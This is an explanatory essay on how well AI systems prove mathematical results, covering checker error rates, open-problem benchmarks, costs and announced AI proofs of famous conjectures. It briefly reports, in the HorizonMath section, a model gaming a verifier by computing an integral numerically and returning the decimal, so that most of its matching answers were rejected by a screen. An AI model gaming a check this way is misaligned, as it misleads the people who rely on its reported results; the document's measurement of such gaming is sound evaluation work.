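A system that usually fails can still be useful if it can try many times. Suppose it has a 3% chance of proving a statement on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.97^100, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one correct proof is about 95%. A checker that never errs will find that proof.

Now suppose the checker accepts every correct proof but also 5% of the wrong ones. On average, 100 attempts contain three correct proofs and 97 wrong ones, so the checker accepts 3 correct proofs and 4.85 wrong ones, a total of 7.85. Only 38% of the accepted proofs are correct. In general, if *p* is the chance of success per attempt and *f* is the share of wrong proofs that the checker accepts, the share of accepted proofs that are correct is *p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

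The same checker can therefore be reliable on easy problems and nearly useless on hard ones:

| Success per attempt | Chance of a correct proof in 100 attempts | Accepted proofs that are correct, if the checker passes 5% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 69% |
| 3% | 95% | 38% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2% |

More attempts don't improve the last column, because they add correct and wrong proofs in the same proportion. A better checker does. But if 3% of attempts succeed, the checker could accept only about one in 600 wrong proofs for 95% of the accepted proofs to be correct. If the statement is false or beyond the system's reach, every accepted proof is wrong, and after 100 attempts there would be a 99% chance of having accepted at least one.

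Adding more AI reviewers helps most when their errors are independent. Two independent checkers that each pass 5% of wrong proofs would together pass only 0.25%, which would raise the share of accepted proofs that are correct from 38% to about 93%. But reviewers that run on the same or similar models tend to miss the same errors. NVIDIA's many model judges, for example, still overrated its two failed Olympiad proofs.

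*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports results on 100 research-level questions with known answers. Five models left 41 questions unsolved after one attempt each. Three of the models then made 20 attempts each, which reduced the number to 16, and three attempts by two models that reason for longer reduced it to two. The testers could find a correct answer among dozens of wrong ones because they already knew what it was. A mathematician with 60 conflicting answers to an open question could not identify a correct one this way.

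The assumption that attempts are independent may also be wrong. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the open problems in the test by Adamczewski and Bloom, with a budget of $300 per problem. It may be able to solve a few of them almost every time and the rest never, rather than having a 3% chance on each problem at every attempt. In that case, 100 attempts would solve few problems that the first did not.

Aletheia's sweep shows how an imperfect checker performs when the system cannot solve most of the problems. Aletheia correctly answered the intended question for 13 problems. For about 27% of the other 687, the checker approved an answer that was flawed or addressed the wrong question. This rate is per problem rather than per attempt, and each round of revision gave a wrong proof another chance to be approved.

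In research without formal checking, attempts that are easy to generate shift the work from finding proofs to reading them. The June round needed 30 experts for 39 submissions, and OpenAI's October release of 372 results was almost ten times as large. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Readers have to rely on experts or other AI systems to check the majority of results, which lack a complete certificate.

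### Checkers and systems that decline to answer

AI systems are not yet dependable substitutes for those experts. *QEDBench* (2026) compared AI and human marking of university-level proofs and found that several AI judges were too generous. The most generous, Llama 4 Maverick, gave marks averaging 0.36 higher than the human experts' marks, on a scale where the best model's proofs averaged 0.91. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

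Researchers now use the June referee reports to test automatic checkers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test in which a checker must find the specific errors the referees reported, rather than just guess whether a proof is right. The test leaves out every submission on which the referees disagreed. This makes the marking fairer but also removes the cases that experts find hard to judge.

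A checker's error rate also depends on what counts as an error. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) treats a gap in a research proof as minor if the solution states the missing claim and gives a coherent route to it, unless there is a verified reason that the route fails. This holds even when the missing argument is difficult. The June referees were stricter and failed ProofCouncil's proof on the eighth problem because it relied on a "fact" that they thought was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. The proof might have passed under the looser policy.

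In October 2026 First Proof began giving negative marks for wrong proofs, to reward systems for recognising their own failures (First Proof, 2026). An openly partial result scored zero, as did a blank. If a wrong proof loses a full point and a correct one earns a full point, a system should submit only when it is more likely than not to be right.

ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten new problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. MerLean, a harness that also uses Astra, solved four, so adding a harness doesn't always help. Humanize, which runs on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. Every proof it submitted contained major errors, even though it could have reported a partial result without penalty.

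The system that left five problems blank was Anthropic's Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). Siege solved 60% of the problems it submitted, while GPT-6 Astra submitted all ten and solved 70%. Declining half the problems may have spared the referees some wrong proofs, but it did not make Siege's remaining answers more reliable than Astra's. Because there were so few problems and the systems use different models, the comparison is weak evidence about whether declining is a good strategy in general.

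ProofCouncil offers better evidence that a system can improve its results without formal checking. It uses Astra as its main model and solved two more problems than Astra did alone, but cost $1,888 compared with Astra's $36. The problems suited the method because Astra could solve 70% of them in a single run. At that success rate, even if a checker passed 5% of wrong proofs, about 98% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. On open problems, where Astra solved 3%, a much smaller share of the accepted proofs would be correct.

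## Open problems attempted under fixed conditions

First Proof needed 30 experts to mark answers to ten problems, even though the contributors already had proofs. Answers to open problems are harder to mark because there is no proof to compare them with and the testers don't know whether a solution exists. Four tests published in 2026 use a computer to mark the answers. Their testers choose the problems and the budget in advance, so the tests can give a success rate, as tests with known answers do.

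### Two ways to mark without an answer key

One way to test models on open problems is to use those whose solution is a concrete object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a 668-row Hadamard matrix. A verifier then accepts or rejects each submission. This excludes most research mathematics, since most open problems require a proof that something holds in every case, which no single object can provide. Also, if the object does not exist, the task is impossible, and the verifier cannot credit a model for discovering this.

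The other way is to write the conjecture in Lean and ask for a formal proof of either the conjecture or its negation. A false conjecture is then as fair a task as a true one, and the only unsolvable tasks are statements that Lean's axioms can neither prove nor refute. The drawback is that the model has to write its whole argument in Lean, including proofs of any theorems it needs that are missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

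### FrontierMath: Open Problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems uses verifiers. It is separate from the FrontierMath tiers with known answers, although Epoch AI runs both. It began with 14 problems and had 50 by the end of July 2026. Working mathematicians proposed them, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sorts them by how much a solution would matter:

| Tier | What a solution would mean |
|---|---|
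| Moderately interesting | At least two independent teams have tried a problem that is at least ten years old |
| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy to produce work of this standard regularly |
| Major advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note |
| Breakthrough | A candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics |

One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form a particular group, M23. A computer can work out the symmetries of a given polynomial, but there are far too many candidates to search. Other problems require a method that works for every whole number. The verifier can't try them all, so it runs the submitted method on large numbers for which nobody knows an answer. Passing is strong evidence, but not proof, that the method works in general.

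For the *FrontierMath* pilot, Epoch AI asked contributors how long the best-qualified mathematician would have to work full time to have a 50% chance of solving each problem. Contributors answered with ranges, the shortest being one to four weeks and the longest three to ten years. They made these estimates before anyone had finished the tasks, and warned that their guesses might be no better than noise.

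Each model gets four runs per problem, with up to a million output tokens per run and access to Python, a command line and web search. The models in the pilot, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, could generally solve easier variants with known solutions. On the actual problems, they sometimes recognised that the question was open and gave up. Giving up is sometimes correct on this test, unlike in a contest. Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% of the problems, and probably fewer than 40%, have no solution that the verifier could accept.

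Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it, since later models could look up the answer. The test therefore produces a list of solved problems rather than a percentage score. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that two users had gotten GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a 2019 conjecture about hypergraphs, networks in which one link can join more than two points. In August, people working with AI produced the M23 polynomial and the Hadamard matrix, and Epoch AI later added a "human + AI" label for such cases.

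Epoch AI has also had to remove five problems. It removed two because the verifier might have missed a correct solution. One of these, which asked for an algorithm to decide whether a single crossing change can untie a knot, had been the pilot's example of a breakthrough. It removed a third because the object might have been too large to check. The other two turned out to matter less than Epoch AI had thought, and AI systems had already produced solutions to both problems, one of which was the hypergraph conjecture. One would expect AI to solve overrated problems first, because they are also likely to be easier, so removing these two doesn't necessarily show that Epoch AI changed its standard because AI had met it.

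### HorizonMath and OEIS Open

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes HorizonMath, a public set of 113 problems. Many require an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal. One such number is an integral from physics, equal to about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro found a short formula that agrees with the computed value to 140 digits. The verifier normally requires 20 matching digits, and Wang and colleagues regard a matching formula as a strong conjecture until someone proves it.

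A model can also match the digits by cheating, for example by calculating the integral numerically and returning the decimal. A second AI model therefore screens the answers for forbidden methods. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the screen rejected 50 answers with matching numbers and passed ten. Without the screen, the model's score would have been 53% instead of 9%.

GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest setting, had the best score, solving 13 of 113 problems. Ten of the 113 already have solutions and serve as a calibration set. Sol solved seven of those ten (70%) and six of the 103 open problems (about 6%), with the same answer format and marking for both groups. The open problems are probably also harder, so the gap does not measure the effect of being open alone.

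*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) uses Lean and contains 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work to which anyone can submit sequences for volunteer editors to approve. Adamczewski gave models up to $50 per conjecture, and Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of them. On a random sample of 100 conjectures, with up to $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 settled 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol 43%.

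Fable 5 proved a 2025 conjecture for $86. The conjecture is that the remainders left when 1², 2², ..., *n*² are divided by *n* never add up to more than (*n*² − 1)/2. A model disproved another conjecture, from 2013, with a counterexample at 550,172. That problem would have been impossible to solve in a test that accepted only proofs.

These conjectures are open, but many are obscure. One contributor, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and for 47% the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. An AI system translated the conjectures into Lean, and Adamczewski thinks it likely that some translations are wrong, which would tend to make the conjectures easier. The results are good evidence that models can settle neglected questions at low cost, but weaker evidence about questions on which mathematicians have spent years.

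### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős attempts to test the second kind of question. Bloom, who runs the online list of Erdős problems, chose its problems from the 652 still open in August 2026. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, with no upper limit on difficulty, and required that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the choice is personal. For example, seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different.

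The resulting set has 68 conjectures covering 65 problems. Three of the conjectures come from the question of how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the prove-or-disprove format requires a separate conjecture for each. Where Erdős had left a question vague, Bloom picked the version that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. The models therefore never had to work out what Erdős meant, which Aletheia got wrong on 50 problems.

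Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It can run code, use a computer algebra system, delegate work to copies of itself and search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but has no internet access. It can also compile its proof in Lean as it works, so it can check an argument without relying on its own judgment. A separate, protected copy of Lean makes the final check. The test measures how well a model can find a proof when the problem is stated precisely and proofs are checked reliably.

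A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. Its other 66 attempts all reached the spending limit without a verified proof. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none.

The score depends on the budget limit. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so the testers metered its use at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. An attempt at a problem could therefore cost up to $572. After recalculating the costs, the testers excluded a solution to problem 1 because, at $405, it was over the limit. With that solution, the score would have been 4% instead of 3%.

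They also ran Astra repeatedly outside the official test, often with larger budgets and different software settings. Counting these attempts, it solved five of the conjectures at least once.

| Problem | What Astra proved | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of *n* whole numbers have different sums, the largest number can still be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ; Erdős had conjectured otherwise | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
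| 74 | If every finite part of a network is close enough to being colourable with two colours, three colours are enough for the whole; Erdős and two colleagues had suspected otherwise | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from *n* whole numbers have at least a constant times √*n* different prime factors; the earlier bound was a constant times log *n* | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A network of *n* points with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 links contains every tree (a connected network without loops) on *k* points, for *k* up to *n* | 1 of 3 | $363 |
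| 571 | For every fraction *a* from 1 up to but not including 2, some two-colourable network can be avoided only by networks with at most about *n*ᵃ links, and that limit is attainable | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These are serious results. Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, and Astra's proof is surprisingly short. Astra took every ordering of the *n* points, counted the links from the first point to the others, and added up the counts. Each point comes first in (*n* − 1)! orderings, and each of the *m* links has two ends, so the total is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!. Astra then showed by induction that if the network does not contain the tree, this total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!. Dividing by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2, so a network with more links must contain the tree.

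The run that found this proof took 20 hours, and the problem had been open for more than 60 years. A problem's age is thus a poor measure of how long its solution takes to find or write down. An old problem may need a large new theory or only a short argument that everyone has missed, and it is hard to tell which beforehand.

By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's list of solved problems had grown to 17 of the 68. Many of the solutions came from an internal OpenAI model whose results the company released that month in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. That release did not follow the test's rules or its $300 limit, so the 17 solutions are not a score. They do show that a quarter of the problems were solvable within three months, which nobody could have inferred from the test scores of four zeros and one 3%.

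### How much two solutions out of 68 can show

Two successes in 68 attempts is a rate of 2.9%, but so few successes leave the underlying rate uncertain. If the 68 problems were a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's success rate on that pool would run from about 1% to 10%. For a model that solved none, the interval would run from zero to about 5%, which overlaps with Astra's. If Astra and Claude Fable 5 were equally good, and each of the two solutions was equally likely to go to either model, Astra would still get both a quarter of the time.

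The repeated attempts are much better evidence of a difference between the models. After its official run, Astra tried problem 74 five more times and problem 126 three more times, and it succeeded every time, for less than $300 per attempt. The other four models each tried both problems once, and all eight attempts failed. The software settings varied between Astra's attempts, but luck is very unlikely to explain eight successes against eight failures.

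The repeats also show that Astra's 3% is mostly a mixture of problems it can solve reliably and problems it can't solve at all, at least at these budgets, rather than a small chance on every problem. It produced 14 solutions in about 200 attempts, ten of them to problems 74 and 126. It solved none of another 56 conjectures in 172 attempts, two to five on each. It solved problems 1, 548 and 571 less reliably, and on those a second or third attempt was worth making.

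Adamczewski and Bloom believe, after a first look, that Astra found three distinct arguments for problem 74 across its six solutions, and three for problem 126 across its four. The three arguments for problem 126 give different bounds, with the number of prime factors growing like the eighth root, the cube root and the square root of *n*.

### What a solution costs

A solution can cost much more than a single attempt because its cost includes the failed attempts. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost per solution is *c*/*p*. For Astra's official run, that is $300 divided by 0.03, or about $10,000. Uncertainty in the success rate gives this estimate a 95% interval of about $3,000 to $37,000.

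The table gives both costs. For OEIS Open, the last column is an upper estimate because it is calculated as if every failed attempt used its full $50.

| Test | Model | Average cost of a successful attempt | Cost per solved problem, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, October round | GPT-6 Astra | – | $5 |
| OEIS Open, all 492 conjectures | Claude Opus 4.8 | $10 | Up to about $130 |
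| FrontierMath Erdős, official run | GPT-6 Astra | $233 | About $10,000 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | GPT-6 Astra | $326 | More than $44,000 |

The last row comes from the total bill of over $220,000 for five solved problems. Only about 2% of that money went on attempts that succeeded. Some of the rest went on solving problems 74 and 126 repeatedly, so the figure overstates what a mathematician who stopped after the first proof would pay.

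Astra's cost per solved problem was about 2,000 times higher on FrontierMath Erdős than on First Proof, which used problems with known proofs of at most 12 pages and accepted proofs written in ordinary prose. Adamczewski and Bloom nevertheless consider $10,000 modest for an important open problem. That figure excludes the work of the people who select the problem, write it in Lean and try to understand the proof. Bloom's explanations of the five solutions are placeholders until experts write fuller accounts.

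Larger budgets lead to more solved problems, but the gains are modest relative to the extra spending. On OEIS Open, Adamczewski found that spending ten times as much raised the share of conjectures solved by about ten percentage points. A more elaborate agent and a library of papers made no difference on that benchmark. On the Erdős problems, all the solutions to the three additional conjectures cost more than $300, so the official budget would not have covered them.

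### The same models on contests and open problems

In July 2026, outside testers recorded perfect scores for both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on that year's Olympiad problems. Cline, whose trial included both models, said perfect runs by frontier models had already been widely covered. Weeks later, neither model solved any of the 68 Erdős conjectures.

| Test | Were the answers known? | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
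|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad 2026 | Yes | 42 of 42 | 42 of 42 | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Yes | – | – | 98% |
| First Proof, October round | Yes | – | – | 7 of 10 |
| OEIS Open, sample of 100 | No | 44% | 43% | – |
| FrontierMath Erdős | No | 0 of 68 | 0 of 68 | 2 of 68 |

The fall from 42 out of 42 to 0 out of 68 shows that a perfect contest score is compatible with complete failure on important open problems. The results on OEIS Open are evidence against attributing this failure to the missing answer key. Those conjectures were also open, the models had to prove them in Lean, and the budget was smaller, yet Fable 5 and Sol solved more than two-fifths of them. The main difference between the two sets is how the problems were chosen. For OEIS Open, an AI system selected conjectures that were not famous and looked suitable for automated proof, while Bloom selected problems for their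 difficulty and importance.

Bloom's Erdős list was harder still because people had been trying AI models on Erdős problems for months, and he chose only from those that remained. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives his rough estimate that AI had already solved three to five problems of the same calibre, which therefore could not count in the test. One was the unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points in the plane. The selection probably disadvantaged older models most, because any problem they could solve easily had likely been solved before the test began.

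Requiring proofs in Lean may also have hidden some mathematical ability. An OpenAI model's solution to the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary prose, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Mathlib did not yet include. A model with a $300 budget could find such an argument and still score zero. This matters less for OEIS Open, where most conjectures involve only whole numbers and simple operations on them. Astra's solutions to problems 74 and 126 use elementary methods, and its proof of problem 548 is short. This is consistent with Lean filtering out arguments that need more background, but short elementary proofs are also easier to find.

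The order of events further complicates the comparison, because GPT-5.4 Pro solved the hypergraph conjecture in March 2026, four months before any AI system had a perfect Olympiad score. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports that other models then also solved the problem, Claude Opus 4.6 in one of four runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in two of four each. Will Brian, who had posed the conjecture with a colleague, had wondered about the same approach but thought it would be hard to make work.

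Open problems vary so much in difficulty that a success rate means little unless we know which problems were attempted. According to The Decoder, the success rate in a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems was 1% to 2% in January 2026, with the successes concentrated among the easier problems. Astra's 3% in August came from the tenth of the remaining problems that Bloom considered the most difficult and interesting, so the small difference between the two rates understates the improvement.

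## Announced solutions to famous problems

The results that made headlines in 2026 arose outside tests like these. A company, or a mathematician who works for one, announced that a model had settled a famous problem, and other people checked the proof. Such announcements are like medical case reports that describe one patient who recovered after an unusual treatment. A good case report establishes that the patient recovered, but it doesn't show how often the treatment works, because nobody knows how many patients took it and stayed ill.

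| Month of 2026 | Result | AI system | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | The unit distance conjecture is false | Internal OpenAI model | Outside mathematicians, later Lean |
| July | The Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions | Claude Fable 5 | Isabelle |
| September | Solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down | Internal OpenAI model | Lean, with a dispute over the formal statement |
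| October | The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic | Lean, for OpenAI's proof |
| October | 372 families of results on open problems | Internal OpenAI model | Complete Lean certificates for 42% |
| November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Internal Claude models | Lean and several independent checkers |

### The unit distance and Jacobian conjectures

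In 1946 Erdős studied how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) such pairs, where *c* is a constant, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The grid's exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows. OpenAI announced in May that an internal model had found an infinite family of arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount, which disproves the conjecture.

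OpenAI's staff gave the problem to the model. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher there, said in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) that it was a general model, not tuned for mathematics, and that it had worked without human input. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the method as a straightforward query to a chatbot. The AI critic Gary Marcus nevertheless calls the proof AI-assisted. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) agrees with the outside mathematicians who call it AI-generated, but suggests that the two labels may be ends of a continuum. Considering each stage of the work separately resolves part of the disagreement. People chose the question, the model found and wrote the argument, and nine mathematicians then produced a shorter, clearer version in Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the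 Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*.

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that move each point of space to another point using polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first. A counterexample is a map with a constant nonzero determinant that sends two different points to the same place, so it can't be undone. Such a map may be very hard to find, but anyone with a computer algebra program can check it by computing the determinant and where the map sends the two points.

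Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, solved a famous problem in July with Claude Fable 5, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts. Alpöge chose the problem. A few weeks later, the same model solved none of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, where it had no expert to guide it. The two results are therefore compatible, but a reader who knew only about the July success would have badly overestimated the model's chances on the test.

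### Navier–Stokes and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Navier–Stokes problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute since 2000. The problem is whether, according to the Navier–Stokes equations, a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly must always continue to do so. The answer in OpenAI's September proof is no. Scientific American explains that on rare occasions the equations "blow up" and predict infinite speed at some points, which cannot happen in a real fluid.

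How OpenAI came to work on the problem is disputed. In August Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had found a blow-up in the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes after learning of the method the two were using. OpenAI denied this. If Buckmaster is right, other people's work showed OpenAI that it was a promising time to attack the problem, and perhaps how to do so, before the model began. Tao wrote, in remarks reproduced by Willison (2026), that even a rumour of someone's work on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it. An AI company can therefore benefit from mathematicians' judgment of which problems are ready to be solved, even if nobody includes a hint in the prompt.

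The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no unknowns and a list of conditions, each involving three of the unknowns. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* above zero. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI released a refutation on 26 October, with a proof in Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own proof in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), where it says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

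That is a strong statement, but it covers only the discovery of the central idea. It leaves open who decided that Claude should look for a faster algorithm and how many other questions Claude was working on at the time. Claude had its algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release, so it can't have copied the published proof. Two companies' systems reached the same result in one month, which is the closest any of these cases comes to a repeated experiment and makes a fluke less likely.

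### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI's release of 6 October is the only case with something like a success rate. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) counts 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems that the company gave its model. That is a rate of 9.3%. OpenAI says the model fully solved only 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%, so the rate of complete solutions is about 6%. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement put the rate at 45%.

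The model seems to have received little human guidance. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt. However, the company published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results.

Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took computing worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each released result cost about $1,100 to $11,000, including failures. Failed attempts may well have cost more, since a model can stop early once it has found a proof. In the official run of FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra cost about $10,000 per solved problem, also including failures, which is close to the upper end of that range.

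Even so, 9.3% is hard to compare with other success rates. OpenAI chose the problems, and a different choice of 4,000 problems could have produced a rate several times higher or lower. The results also range from minor ones to at least three that Leech and colleagues place at the level of a Fields Medal. Ninety of the apparent proofs concern problems on an AI-generated list of the 500 most important open problems.

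### The Riemann hypothesis

A long-known formula estimates how many prime numbers there are below any number *x*. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the formula's error is at most a constant times √*x* log *x*. Alpöge's proof, announced on 20 November 2026, also covers the generalised hypothesis, a similar claim about the primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

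An unreleased version of Claude had already tried to prove the hypothesis, in a project Anthropic described in August. It went through about 650 ideas, used some 60 subagents and wrote 31 million tokens, while the people involved offered little more than encouragement. It failed, but unintentionally produced a new result on a related question. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check its findings, and Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined them. The number theorist James Maynard saw "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*.

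The successful attempt took a different route and had much more human direction. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's note describing it. The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who found a new way to prove a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits the number of points with some property by constructing a polynomial that equals zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeated zeros separately. If it has a zero repeated *m* times at each of *N* points, then *mN* can't exceed *D*, so *N* is at most *D*/*m*, and a larger *m* gives a tighter limit.

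A function has a repeated zero where both it and its derivative are zero, but nobody knew how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified version of the problem, and he steered Claude to a full-sized setting that resembled it. Claude proposed imitating repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, which Alpöge expected would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". By his account, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and the two then wrote the argument in Lean.

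Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result called the Stepanov determinant, to 16 November. By November, unlike in August, an expert was choosing the direction, and there was new published work to draw on, some of it by another company's AI. The model may also have improved. Nobody has tried the November problem with one of these changes removed, so it is not known how much each contributed. The passages that Mowshowitz quotes also contain no cost or number of failed attempts to compare with the August figures.

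The case is very strong evidence about proving but weaker evidence about autonomy. Number theorists had failed to solve the problem for more than 150 years, and at least one decisive idea came from Claude. But the question dated from 1859 and its exact formal statement was already in Mathlib, so the first two stages of research were complete before the project began. A specialist at Anthropic who had already spent several months working with Claude on hard problems also helped find the approach. Claude took the lead most in carrying out that approach.

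### Certification within a day

Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, whereas referees normally take months to check a proof of this importance.

1. Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the version in Mathlib.
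2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement and not a lookalike? Volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed the match.
4. Is every step valid? Lean's kernel accepted the proof, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound. The volunteers also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the work on the university's computers. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

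Speed was possible largely because the formal statement existed before the proof, whereas the formal statement of Navier–Stokes was in dispute. An old problem that specialists have already stated in Lean is close to ideal for a system that cannot be trusted to judge its own work, but few research questions have been formalized in advance.

The proof's great length turned out to be a poor guide to its difficulty. Alpöge first said there was no readable paper because it would run to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted that the number was a joke and that he had let the proof grow for fun, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which puts the real length at 60,000 pages. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a 300,000-line proof of the same theorems and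 a compact edition of 76,000 lines. The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the first proof and passed the same kinds of checks.

### Whether an unread proof is progress

No human has read all 17 million lines. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", Kevin Buzzard is quoted as saying in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026). Tao considers a proof incomplete until somebody can explain it, so by his standard this one would be unfinished. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable to serve its purpose. In their view, proof differs from other evidence because a mathematician can check it without taking anyone's word. Somebody who believes the Riemann hypothesis because of the Lean check is relying on software and on the people who ran it.

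The mathematician and writer Kit Yates calls the proof of the Riemann hypothesis perhaps the most momentous event in the history of modern mathematics. Yates's *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) points out that hundreds of published results begin with the words "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of them now hold unconditionally, whether or not anyone opens the files.

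Yates's point shows that "empty" is the wrong word. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true, and now they know. De Toffoli and Duede are right that this knowledge rests partly on trust, but so does most knowledge of long proofs outside one's own specialty. Here, anyone with enough computing power can also rerun the checks. Their objection is stronger against the idea that mathematicians have already learned something about primes from the proof. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, makes a similar distinction about OpenAI's October results. He expects mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with the ideas in those papers, if and when they understand them.

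People are working on the explanation, mostly with AI. Rubinstein directed Claude, Codex and Gemini in writing a 265-page guide, but it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others that it does not prove. McBurnett lists a 73-page account that states which steps it assumes, an interactive map of the argument, and an extension of the method to further versions of the hypothesis. The company Axiom produced the extension within ten days, and it so far assumes three published theorems. That speed suggests that the ideas are usable, but not that people understand them.

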